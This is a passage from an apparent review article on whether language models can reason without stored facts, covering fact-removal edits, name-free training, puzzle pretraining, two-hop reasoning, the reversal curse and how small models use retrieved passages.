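The two TriviaQA rows show the pattern proponents of a reasoning core would hope for. The model did slightly better without the Wikipedia page before the edit, but clearly better with it afterwards.

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent of its original level, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed. Proponents of looking facts up want to put this rare kind of fact in an external store.

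The loss in mathematics is less welcome. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model used the same words to work out 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and both wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answered 260, but the edited one answered 220.

The model still planned the solution correctly but got the addition wrong. Merullo and colleagues give two possible reasons but could not tell which was right. A model of this size may have memorized many sums, as a child memorizes times tables, or exact calculation may depend on finely tuned weights that little other text uses. Scores also fell from 62.4 to 39.6 on counting objects and by a third on a hard set of mathematics questions, but stayed level on computer science questions from the same collection.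 A calculator could make up for much of this, but a reasoning core without one would have to keep some narrowly used weights that hold no encyclopedic facts.

### What the edit does not settle

The edited model kept at least 74 percent of its closed-book ability. Merullo and colleagues changed only three layers, and they do not claim to have removed any memory permanently, since earlier work found that such memories can return with further training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can still reason logically after losing some facts. It does not test a model with few facts left, and this model had learned to reason before any facts were removed.

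Some of the logic results are also weaker than the percentages suggest. In one test, the model must track seven objects as people swap them. Its score went from 15.2% to 16.8%, but guessing among seven answers would give about 14%. The model couldn't do the task to begin with, so this test can't show whether removing stored facts harms the ability.

The edit raised the score on true-or-false expressions by 4.8 points, and Merullo and colleagues present one example as improved reasoning. The task is to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is False. The edited model answered correctly despite grouping the expression wrongly and evaluating "False or not (True)" as true, when it is false. One example doesn't discredit the whole test, but a higher score on questions with two possible answers is weak evidence of better logic.

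Merullo and colleagues write that their results could possibly suggest training smaller models to specialize in reasoning, and they leave this for later work.

### Recall and reasoning in an unedited model

Another approach leaves the weights alone and controls whether the model may reason before it answers. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, gave 15 models the multiple-choice questions in MMLU twice. In the fast version, the model had to answer at once with a single letter. In the slow version, it thought the question through in writing first. They treated fast accuracy as a measure of recall and the difference between the two as the contribution of reasoning:

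gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy = (wrong answers corrected) − (right answers spoiled),

with each term given as a share of all questions.

The gain depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the 15 models, reasoning added 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It added nothing in psychology and sociology. It lowered scores by 3.0 points in political science and by 1.4 in history, where a model usually can't derive a fact it doesn't know.

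It also depended on size, though reasoning corrected errors at similar rates in small and large models:

| Model | Fast accuracy | Slow accuracy | Wrong answers that reasoning corrected | Right answers that reasoning spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 53.9 | 50.0 | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4% | 52.6% |
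| Llama, 70 billion | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1% | 7.2% |

The smallest models reasoned their way from right answers to wrong ones. Yang and colleagues think larger models do this less because they know more and so bring fewer false facts into their reasoning. If so, this supports the sceptics, since a small core would make the same mistakes unless it looked things up at each step. But larger models differ from smaller ones in more than knowledge. The smallest models may also have been more easily confused by their own long answers, and more of their initial right answers may have been lucky guesses.

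However, subtracting fast accuracy from slow accuracy does not cleanly isolate reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), researchers extracted the facts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while reasoning about a question and gave the model only that list. It answered considerably better than with dummy versions of the set-up, even when they turned reasoning off. Writing down related facts helped the model recall the one it needed. Some of the gain that Yang and colleagues credit to reasoning may therefore be recall, and a model with few facts in its weights would have fewer related facts to recall.

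Yang and colleagues also found that a model's lower layers behaved similarly in fast and slow mode, while its higher layers diverged. They infer that recall happens in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. The Goodfire edit does not fit a strict version of this, because changing layers in the upper third of the network damaged recall far more than logic. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared activity inside models across 24 tests and also found systematic differences between those that mainly need facts and those that mainly need reasoning. But it places the tests on a continuum, since most need both, and makes no claim about causes.

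### Which training texts a reasoning answer depends on

All of this concerns models that have finished training. To see what a model learned to reason from, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced answers back to the training text. Ideally they would have removed one document, trained the model again and seen how the answer changed. That is far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

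influence of document x on an answer = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) describes how training on the document would change the weights, ∇f describes how the model's loss on the answer changes with the weights, and H is the matrix of the training loss's curvatures. They estimated H with a method closely related to the one Goodfire used.

The researchers studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution of a linear equation.

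Factual and mathematical questions depended on different documents. For 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents. The figure was 30 percent for the larger model, which was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. Answers to the mathematical questions appeared in the top 500 twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The influential documents for those questions tended to demonstrate a method. One for the slope questions was a short JavaScript function that computes the slope between two points and handles vertical lines separately. Text or code explaining how to find a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger.

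A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, even when the numbers differed. For factual questions, a document's influence on one question mostly did not predict its influence on another. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents and were not retrieving stored solutions.

The researchers scored a sample of 2.5 billion tokens because scoring the whole training set would have taken too much computation. The most influential documents for mathematics might have been so rare that the sample missed them, in which case the model could be retrieving answers after all. The researchers think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained intermediate answers for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents containing them had little influence. The tasks were also very simple, and the study covers no reasoning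 outside mathematics.

These results seem to support Karpathy's plan to filter the training text down to the parts that teach thinking. However, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the documents that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train on afterwards. For example, a page about slopes may help only a model that has already learned language from millions of pages about other things.

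### Puzzles with no facts in them

Later experiments tested this by changing the training data. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained models on puzzles that contain no facts about the world. Each puzzle lists instructions for a stack, a pile in which the last item added is the first removed. Given "push A, push B, remove one, push C", the model has to predict that A and C remain. After this warm-up, which used about 1 percent of the training tokens, the models trained on ordinary web text.

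The warm-up improved answers to questions that require joining several facts in order. Shinnick and colleagues tested models with 135 and 360 million weights, giving them the relevant paragraphs with each question. On one set of these questions, the smaller model's score rose by 3.9 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. Scores did not consistently improve on questions that only compare two independent facts. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed. It also disappeared when the puzzles came after the ordinary text, and mixing them into that text helped far less than starting with them.

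A model can thus at least begin to learn to keep track of intermediate results without any facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes similar warm-ups for models with up to 1.3 billion weights, which then reached the same loss with 55 to 86 percent of the usual data. The paper presents this as a promising sign for separating knowledge from reasoning. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a puzzle generator and reports that mixing many kinds of symbolic puzzle into training improved reasoning without harming the prediction of ordinary text. This result is more encouraging about mixing than that of the stack experiment, perhaps because the puzzles were more varied. In all these experiments, the models trained on ordinary text, including facts, as well as on the puzzles.

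### A small model trained on worked answers

*HRM-Text*, from MIT and the company Sapient Intelligence, goes further in changing the training text. It skips the usual phase of training on raw web pages and trains a model with 1 billion weights only on pairs of instructions and answers, computing the loss only on the answers. The model trained on 40 billion distinct tokens, some of them more than once, for a total of 60 billion. Training took 46 hours on 16 processors and cost about $1,500.

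The network has a part that updates quickly and a part that updates slowly. To predict each token, it runs three fast updates followed by a slow one, then repeats the sequence once. Because it reuses the same weights each time, it does about four times as much computation per token as an ordinary network of its size, but has no more room to store facts.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (word problems) | MMLU (school and university subjects) |
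|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 0.06 trillion | 56.2 | 84.5 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary network, same training method | 1 billion | 0.17 trillion | 48.4 | 75.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 48.0 | 77.7 | 58.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 40.0 | 75.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 36 trillion | 34.2 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 7 trillion | 22.4 | 78.9 | 67.4 |

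HRM-Text beat every larger model in the table at mathematics but trailed three of them on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. Its developers say that broad factual coverage is "more sensitive to model scale and data breadth". This agrees with Li's finding that model developers keep fitting more reasoning into each weight, but not more obscure facts. The unusual network explains only part of the result, because an ordinary network trained by the same method (second row) matched Llama 3.2 on MATH with a third of the weights.

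The developers checked whether test questions had leaked into the training text, and found no significant effect on the mathematics scores. But the training text contains a lot of worked mathematics, which gives HRM-Text an advantage on those two tests over models trained mostly on web pages.

HRM-Text did not learn without facts, either. Its training collection includes 60.8 million documents of rewritten Wikipedia material, and the developers used up to 10 million of them. At their average length, that is about 3.6 billion tokens, or 9 percent of the total. Much of the rest consists of synthetic answers written by other models, which had learned from facts in the usual way. HRM-Text's score of 60.7 on MMLU also requires considerable school knowledge. HRM-Text therefore shows that a model can become good at mathematics problems with far less text than usual, but its developers did not measure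 how few facts it needs.

### Training on text without names

In the closest thing to a direct test, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026, *Knowledgeless Language Models*) replaced the names of people, places, organizations, products and works with placeholders before training, but kept dates and numbers. A person might be PERSON184 throughout one document and have a different placeholder in the next, so the model could follow a story but not connect it to anyone in particular. For each model, they also trained a comparison model on the original text with the same network, amount of training and settings. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion weights.

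These are the results for the pair with 1.7 billion weights and the most training, 20 billion tokens:

| Test | Ordinary twin | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Factual statements to complete, no text supplied | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| The same, with text supplied | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions with hidden steps (StrategyQA) | 66.7 | 71.6 |
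| How physical objects behave (PIQA) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

The model lost almost all its specific facts and did better on all three tests of everyday reasoning. Using less training text, the researchers also compared hiding none, half, three-quarters and all of the names. As the share of hidden names rose, closed-book accuracy fell from 34.1 to 20.9, 9.0 and 2.9, while the average on the everyday tests rose from 55.6 to 55.9, 58.4 and 60.8. Hiding the same proportion of tokens at random brought almost none of this improvement, so noise in the training text does not explain it.

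In one example, the model, which had never learned who played Jack in *Titanic*, had to judge whether that actor was born in Los Angeles. The supplied text, with placeholders for all the names, stated that one person had portrayed another and that the first person was born in a certain place. The model answered this two-hop question correctly by joining the two facts, while its ordinary counterpart answered that the information was insufficient.

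In a less reassuring example, the model was asked whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water, but the software had replaced "microwave" with PRODUCT195. The model correctly answered no. Unless some other text told it what PRODUCT195 was, it can't have reasoned its way to that answer, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. One table gives 69.2 on CommonsenseQA for a model trained without names, though no score in the main results exceeds 48.3.

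The researchers fine-tuned every model on practice questions for each test, because the models were too small and too briefly trained to do well otherwise. They did not test mathematics or long chains of reasoning. The model lacked only knowledge tied to names. Its training text still included the facts that presidents hold office and that actors are born somewhere, which is the general knowledge that Karpathy, like Zhao and colleagues, wants a core to keep. The experiment supports their distinction between general and specific knowledge more than it supports the idea of a model with no knowledge.

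It also adds to the evidence from lookup-trained models, which Feldman and colleagues found scored about the same on language understanding as their ordinary counterparts. Unlike the models that Cohen and colleagues trained, those models still read every name in their training text.

### Using facts and learning from them

Whether a trained model needs its stored facts to reason depends on what it is reasoning about. With many of its rarer facts removed, the Goodfire model could still follow rules and read a supplied text almost as well. Reasoning about history or politics depends mostly on facts, and thinking longer did not supply the missing ones. Small models lack needed facts more often than large ones, and *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* found that they also benefit less from help, so looking facts up may not fully make up for what a small model doesn't know.

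The evidence on learning is thinner. Models can learn everyday inference from text stripped of names, and they can learn some of the skill of tracking intermediate steps from puzzles. Nobody has yet withheld specific facts from the training of a model large enough to solve hard problems and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained with those facts.

The difference matters for building a core. If models need specific facts to learn to reason, but not afterwards, a developer would have to train an ordinary model first and then remove its facts. Cohen and colleagues tried a version of this by further training an ordinary model on text without names. Its closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1 to 28.5, compared with 2.9 for a model that had never seen the names. Karpathy's alternative is to leave the large model intact and have it teach a small one. The small model would then hold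 few facts, but it would have learned to reason from a model that had learned them all.

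## Facts in the context compared with facts in the weights

A reasoning core would work mostly with facts it had just looked up, while an ordinary model can also use facts it learned in training. Two-hop questions are a good way to compare the two, because a model has to find one fact and then use it to find another.

### One question, answered two ways

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models facts about invented couples. The models learned that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

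If the model has both facts in its weights and must answer immediately, the question passes through the network's layers only once. Early layers have to turn "Russ's spouse" into an internal representation of Hay, and later layers have to use it to find Hay's birthplace. This can go wrong in two ways. Models seem to store each fact in a few neighboring layers, so if Hay's birthplace sits in layer 10 and Russ's marriage in layer 20, the network identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. The representation of Hay may also be unsuitable, because training on the marriage taught the network to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on the birthplace taught it to respond to "Hay" as an input.

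Writing out the steps avoids both problems. The model first writes that Russ is married to Hay, and every new token starts another pass through all the layers. "Hay" is now a word in the context, as it was in the training text about Hay's birth, so the model only has to recall one fact.

If the context contains both facts, the model doesn't have to recall anything from its weights. Attention, the mechanism that lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions, can find "Hay" beside "Russ" and "Showing" beside "Hay". The network still has to make these lookups in order if it answers in one pass, but the text is available at every layer.

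A reasoning core with a fact store would work more like a model that writes out its steps. It would look up Russ's spouse, receive "Hay" as text, and then look up Hay's birthplace. Because it doesn't need to join two stored facts in a single pass, failures at that task are a bigger problem for ordinary models than for this proposal.

### What early models could not do with stored facts

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." The models then could not answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" GPT-4 had the same trouble with real people. It correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 percent of the time, but the reverse, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", only 33 percent of the time.

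The models did far better when the fact was in the context. Berglund and colleagues put each statement in the prompt, along with three worked examples of the task, and asked for the reverse. Versions of GPT-3 with 350 million to 175 billion weights got 97 to 100 percent right. The smallest is about the size of the larger Co-LMLM, so reversing a fact in the context doesn't take a large network. In another experiment, a 350-million-weight model trained on descriptions followed by names gave the right name for 99.9 percent of the descriptions but never gave the right description for a name.

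The next-token loss helps explain the failure, because a sentence that begins with Hawthorne's name trains the model to predict the title from the name but not the name from the title. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that fix the problem and found that they work only if the model also has to predict the name. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. If so, a fact the model can recall in both directions takes up space in the weights twice.

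A store can have a similar problem. The key of a Co-LMLM entry comes from a question such as "When was Stefan Gierowski born?", so a search for people born on 21 May 1925 might miss the entry. But once the entry is in the context, the model can get from the name to the date or from the date to the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2023 that models also had trouble with simpler uses of stored facts. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught them to answer questions about some of those people and tested them on the rest. One model could state every person's birth month, but after 25,000 practice questions it still could not say whether the month was even-numbered unless it wrote the month down first. Models that had to say which of two people had the higher-ranked attribute, such as a university, barely beat guessing after 2.5 million practice questions. Models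 almost never named the right person when given a birth date and other details. Practice with written steps didn't help a model that had to answer without them. By contrast, GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in a question was even without writing down the sum, so the difficulty was in using facts from the weights rather than in the arithmetic.

Balesni and colleagues tested two-hop questions on four models, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They trained the models on 693 couples, with 30 wordings of every question. For 450 couples, the training included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to join the facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models recalled these separate facts almost perfectly, and they usually answered the two-hop questions about these 243 couples when they wrote out the steps.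 When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The researchers then forced Llama to learn the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in its upper ones. The model still failed, so the order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. It had some success when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt listed them among facts about ten other couples. It also answered about 20 percent of questions that combined an invented fact with a real one from its original training, such as who created a fictional person's favorite programming language. Its score was limited because it knew the real fact only about 65 percent of the time.

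### Why the second step fails

Later experiments used small models and invented data so that researchers could control every fact the models saw. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people with friends and enemies and asked models two-hop questions, such as when a person's closest friend was born. Models with 124 to 774 million weights recalled single facts 93 to 97 percent of the time but answered about 1 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 76 percent. Accuracy for people who had never appeared in such text stayed at 1 or 2 percent with all nine methods of adding the text. The models had apparently learned associations for particular people rather than a general method of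 joining facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied where an eight-layer network fails on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. By layer 5, the network had correctly identified the person or thing that links the facts, but the second step failed in the layers above. When the network learns a single fact, its lower layers already work out the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. This training therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look up a fact about something the lower layers have just identified. The network answered a two-hop question correctly if its second fact had appeared as the second step of some question in training, and failed otherwise.

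Zhang and colleagues then gave the network's top four layers the same weights as its bottom four, so that the question runs through the same layers twice. On the second pass, the layers that store facts receive "Hay" as an input and can look up the birthplace. This looped network answered all the types of two-hop question that the original network had failed. However, *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that a looped network answered almost none of the questions whose linking entity had appeared in no two-hop example. Zhang and Chen designed three loops that pass this entity on in the form the network uses for an input word. Two of the three did almost perfectly when trained only to predict answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the new loops improved and then got worse, although they could still recall both facts.

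### Retests on current models

Large models have become much better at combining stored facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without writing any steps. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. On three-hop questions, the scores were 3.9, 7 and 34 percent. The two newer models scored this high only when Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave them extra tokens to compute on. Without the numbers, Gemini's two-hop score was 46 percent. Gemini's scores are slightly uncertain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off its reasoning and instead counted any response that included reasoning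 as wrong.

Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8 percent right when it could write out its reasoning before answering. Writing out the steps makes a large difference even for a model that knows nearly all the facts.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does better still. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 questions. In one group of questions, the model has to work out which inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Each row of the table adds a step to finding the city that the airport serves.

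| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The study is small, with 20 to 50 attempts per question, and Subramani wrote the questions to find the models' limits. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from a looped network, which gives it several chances to recall facts from its early layers. OpenAI credits greater general intelligence instead. Either way, this skill has appeared in very large models that store many facts. Looped networks might bring it to smaller models, but they gave mixed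 results in the controlled experiments.

Current models still have the reversal problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it fill in the rest. They then asked four questions about the fact without the article, two in the order of the original sentence and two reversed. The models did worse on the reversed questions, except when they could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the facts but could not always recall them in the reverse direction.

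GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without written reasoning they couldn't reliably recall 25 to 33 percent of them. The gap in recall between well-known and obscure facts was often more than 25 points, while the gap in storage was only a few points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. A lookup would help here too, because the model would no longer need to find the fact in its weights. Li's harder questions about obscure facts seem different. Extended reasoning didn't raise scores on the most obscure ones, probably because models hadn't stored the answers.

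### The same facts, trained in or placed in the context

Comparisons between stored and looked-up facts usually mix up where the facts are with how often the model has seen them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, dealt with this by inventing facts and giving the same ones to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either by continuing its training on the documents (fine-tuning) or by putting the documents in its context. They scored the model by which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability.

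The first test used Berglund and colleagues' data on fictional celebrities. The fine-tuned model scored near zero on the reversed facts, because it always gave the highest probability to names it had learned to produce in training. With the whole data set in the context, the model was almost always right.

Putting facts in the context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on other data. One set held a hundred statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether the model could tell that glon are less dangerous than femp. The model still did better with the statements in its context. Another set held 69 pairs of premises, such as that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, from which the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning led to some correct conclusions, perhaps because word associations are enough for the easiest patterns, but the model did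 much better with the premises in its context.

The most realistic set described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles modeled on Wikipedia. The categories and their properties were real, but nonsense words replaced the usual words for them. Fine-tuning worked better on this set than in the reversal experiments, because other statements about a category also gave clues to the reversed fact. Putting the facts in the context still worked moderately better than fine-tuning for reversals and for conclusions that join several facts. It barely helped when training had given only the broader group a category belongs to and the model had to infer the rest.

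Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to close most of the gap. They had a model read the documents in its context and write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often worked better than only putting the documents in the context. The facts ended up in the weights, but reasoning over them in the context had made them usable. The researchers tested only one model, and the nonsense words may have made its reasoning worse, particularly over long contexts.

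A smaller comparison with current models supports the same conclusion. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of the facts needed for each hop, such as every Nobel laureate in physics by year, and repeated the question and tables. Without writing any steps, the model answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-hop questions. When it had to rely on its weights alone, it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31 percent of the two-hop questions right. The tables made the task easier than reading ordinary prose, because the model only had to match one entry to the next.

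*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If a text fits in a model's context and the model retains it, fine-tuning on that text can't give the model new information. If the fine-tuned model still does better, the model with the text in its context must be failing to use some of it, and the difference in performance is a lower bound on that failure. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful check on how well a core reads.

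Facts in the weights have an advantage over facts in the context in at least one design. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) describes a network that learns to predict representations of concepts instead of the next word. It largely overcame the reversal problem and could combine facts while it was learning them. On large arithmetic problems, it beat leading models that had the facts in their contexts. Models' trouble using stored facts therefore seems to come partly from how the models are trained, and better training could reduce the advantage of looking facts up.

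### Small models with two facts in the context

Most of the good results for facts in the context come from large models or from questions about a single fact, so they are weak evidence that a small core could combine two facts it has looked up. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models could combine two premises, such as "Socrates is human" and "humans are mortal", but tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting premises. A three-layer network that they trained on such problems guessed for a long time, then suddenly learned to ignore the distractions and reached 100 percent accuracy. A small network can therefore do the task if it is trained on enough of these problems.

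Ordinary training doesn't seem to provide that practice. In November 2026, Allen-Zhu reported a test of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last is a question that requires combining the two kinds of fact. Random guessing gets a third right. After general training on a trillion tokens of text, transformers with 8 billion weights got about half right, and no other model reliably beat guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the transformers' advantage. Changing the wording, answer format or network design made no real difference.

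A core with 1 billion weights would probably do no better in a single pass, so it would have to write out its steps. Writing them out is easier for a core than for a model that answers from its weights, because each lookup already puts its result in the context as text.

### What a longer context costs

Accuracy falls as the context fills up. Lampinen and colleagues had to cut their largest data sets to an eighth of their size before putting them in the context, partly because the documents interfered with one another. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Most models' scores fell by about the same amount each time the text doubled in length, up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, some models' scores collapsed. Models that reason before answering scored higher at every length and lost a smaller share of their ability as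 the text got longer.

Most models answer less accurately as the context grows, and some of the added errors are invented answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models answering questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss in accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. One model lost nothing, but Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, lost 28.3 points, and the share of its answers that described things absent from the documents rose from 42 to 54 percent.

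Length matters less if the task is easy. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did well on texts of 128,000 tokens, but all their scores fell sharply as the questions became harder. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many short items to process at once, then added irrelevant text that raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens. This made little difference, while adding more items lowered accuracy. A core might therefore have more trouble with many separate facts than with a few long passages.

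Training a model to handle long texts can also make it worse at other things. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared short-context and long-context versions of the Phi-3 and OLMo 3 models, and the long-context versions scored significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. In the paper's own training runs, multiple-choice scores at every model size began to fall once the training texts were longer than 2,000 tokens. This is a problem for Altman's ideal of a tiny model with a trillion tokens of context. A core that fetches a few words at a time needs a long context less.

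Longer contexts take more computation too. *The Efficiency Frontier* (2026) explains that the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length, because each token can draw on every earlier one. Ten times as much text therefore needs about a hundred times as much attention computation.

Lookups also take time even when they add few words, because the model has to wait for each one. The lookups for a two-hop question can't run at the same time, since the second query depends on the result of the first. At the speeds Feldman and colleagues measured, producing the queries for a five-hop question would take about 145 milliseconds if the model wrote them as text, or 11 if it used its hidden state, and the model would also have to wait for five searches in a row. GPT-6 Astra can sometimes answer such a question from its weights without any lookups or written steps.

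### When the context contradicts the weights

If a company has just replaced its chief executive, a model's weights still hold the old name, while a news article in its context may give the new one. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore the context in cases like this. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) notes that models with retrieval may rely on retrieved evidence too little or too much.

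When the text contradicts what the model has stored in its weights, some attention heads, the units that carry out attention, push the output toward the answer in the text, and others push it toward the answer in the weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that researchers first hoped to make a model follow its context by adjusting a single head, but later found that such adjustments are unreliable because heads can switch roles when the contradiction changes slightly.

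*Memory vs. Context?* describes two other kinds of conflict. Passages in the context can contradict one another, and a model's weights can give different answers to different wordings of the same question. A core that had never learned the chief executive's name would have neither an old name nor inconsistent answers about the name in its weights, so it should follow the article more reliably.

A small reasoning core would still have to deal with contradictory passages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models handled contradictions poorly and favored whichever evidence came first, although their internal activity showed signs that they had detected the conflict. A core would depend on lookups more than an ordinary model does, so it would be more exposed to this problem unless someone kept the store consistent.

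The evidence for the core's advantage is indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that their model trained without names completed factual statements better than its ordinary twin when given the relevant text, as one would expect if stored facts interfered with reading. But they didn't test what the models did when the text contradicted something they had learned. The Goodfire edit, which removed some stored facts from a finished model, slightly lowered its open-book scores instead of raising them. A direct test would give a lookup-trained model and its ordinary twin the same passages, some with altered facts, and count how often each followed the text.

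Following the text is an advantage only if the text is right. A core would keep its general knowledge, so it might notice a passage in which someone dies before being born. But if a passage gave a plausible but wrong birth date for Napoleon, an ordinary model could compare it with the date in its weights, while the core could check it only by doing another lookup.

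## Whether small models use what they retrieve

A reasoning core would have to make good use of the text it looks up. Pandey (2026), *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found that ordinary small models often don't. Even when given a passage that contained the answer, a 7-billion-weight model correctly answered only 14.6 percent of the questions it couldn't answer alone. Small models trained to search do much better, but still have trouble with questions that take several lookups.

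### Passages that contain the answer

Pandey tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion weights on 1,000 questions. Half came from Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. The store held 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2 percent of English Wikipedia.

Four of the models answered the questions without any passage, with passages that a search program found, and with a passage that Pandey picked because it contained the words of the correct answer. The main results cover only the 756 questions for which such a passage existed. Pandey also used the run without passages to sort the questions into those each model knew and those it didn't. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, apart from capital letters, articles and punctuation.

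| Model size | Share of questions it knew | Unknown questions, search results | Unknown questions, passage with the answer | Known questions, search results | Known questions, passage with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million weights | 1.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

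The smallest model knew only 11 answers, so its zeros in the last two columns mean little. The other three lost 42 to 57 percent of their correct answers when given a passage that contained the answer, and more when given search results.

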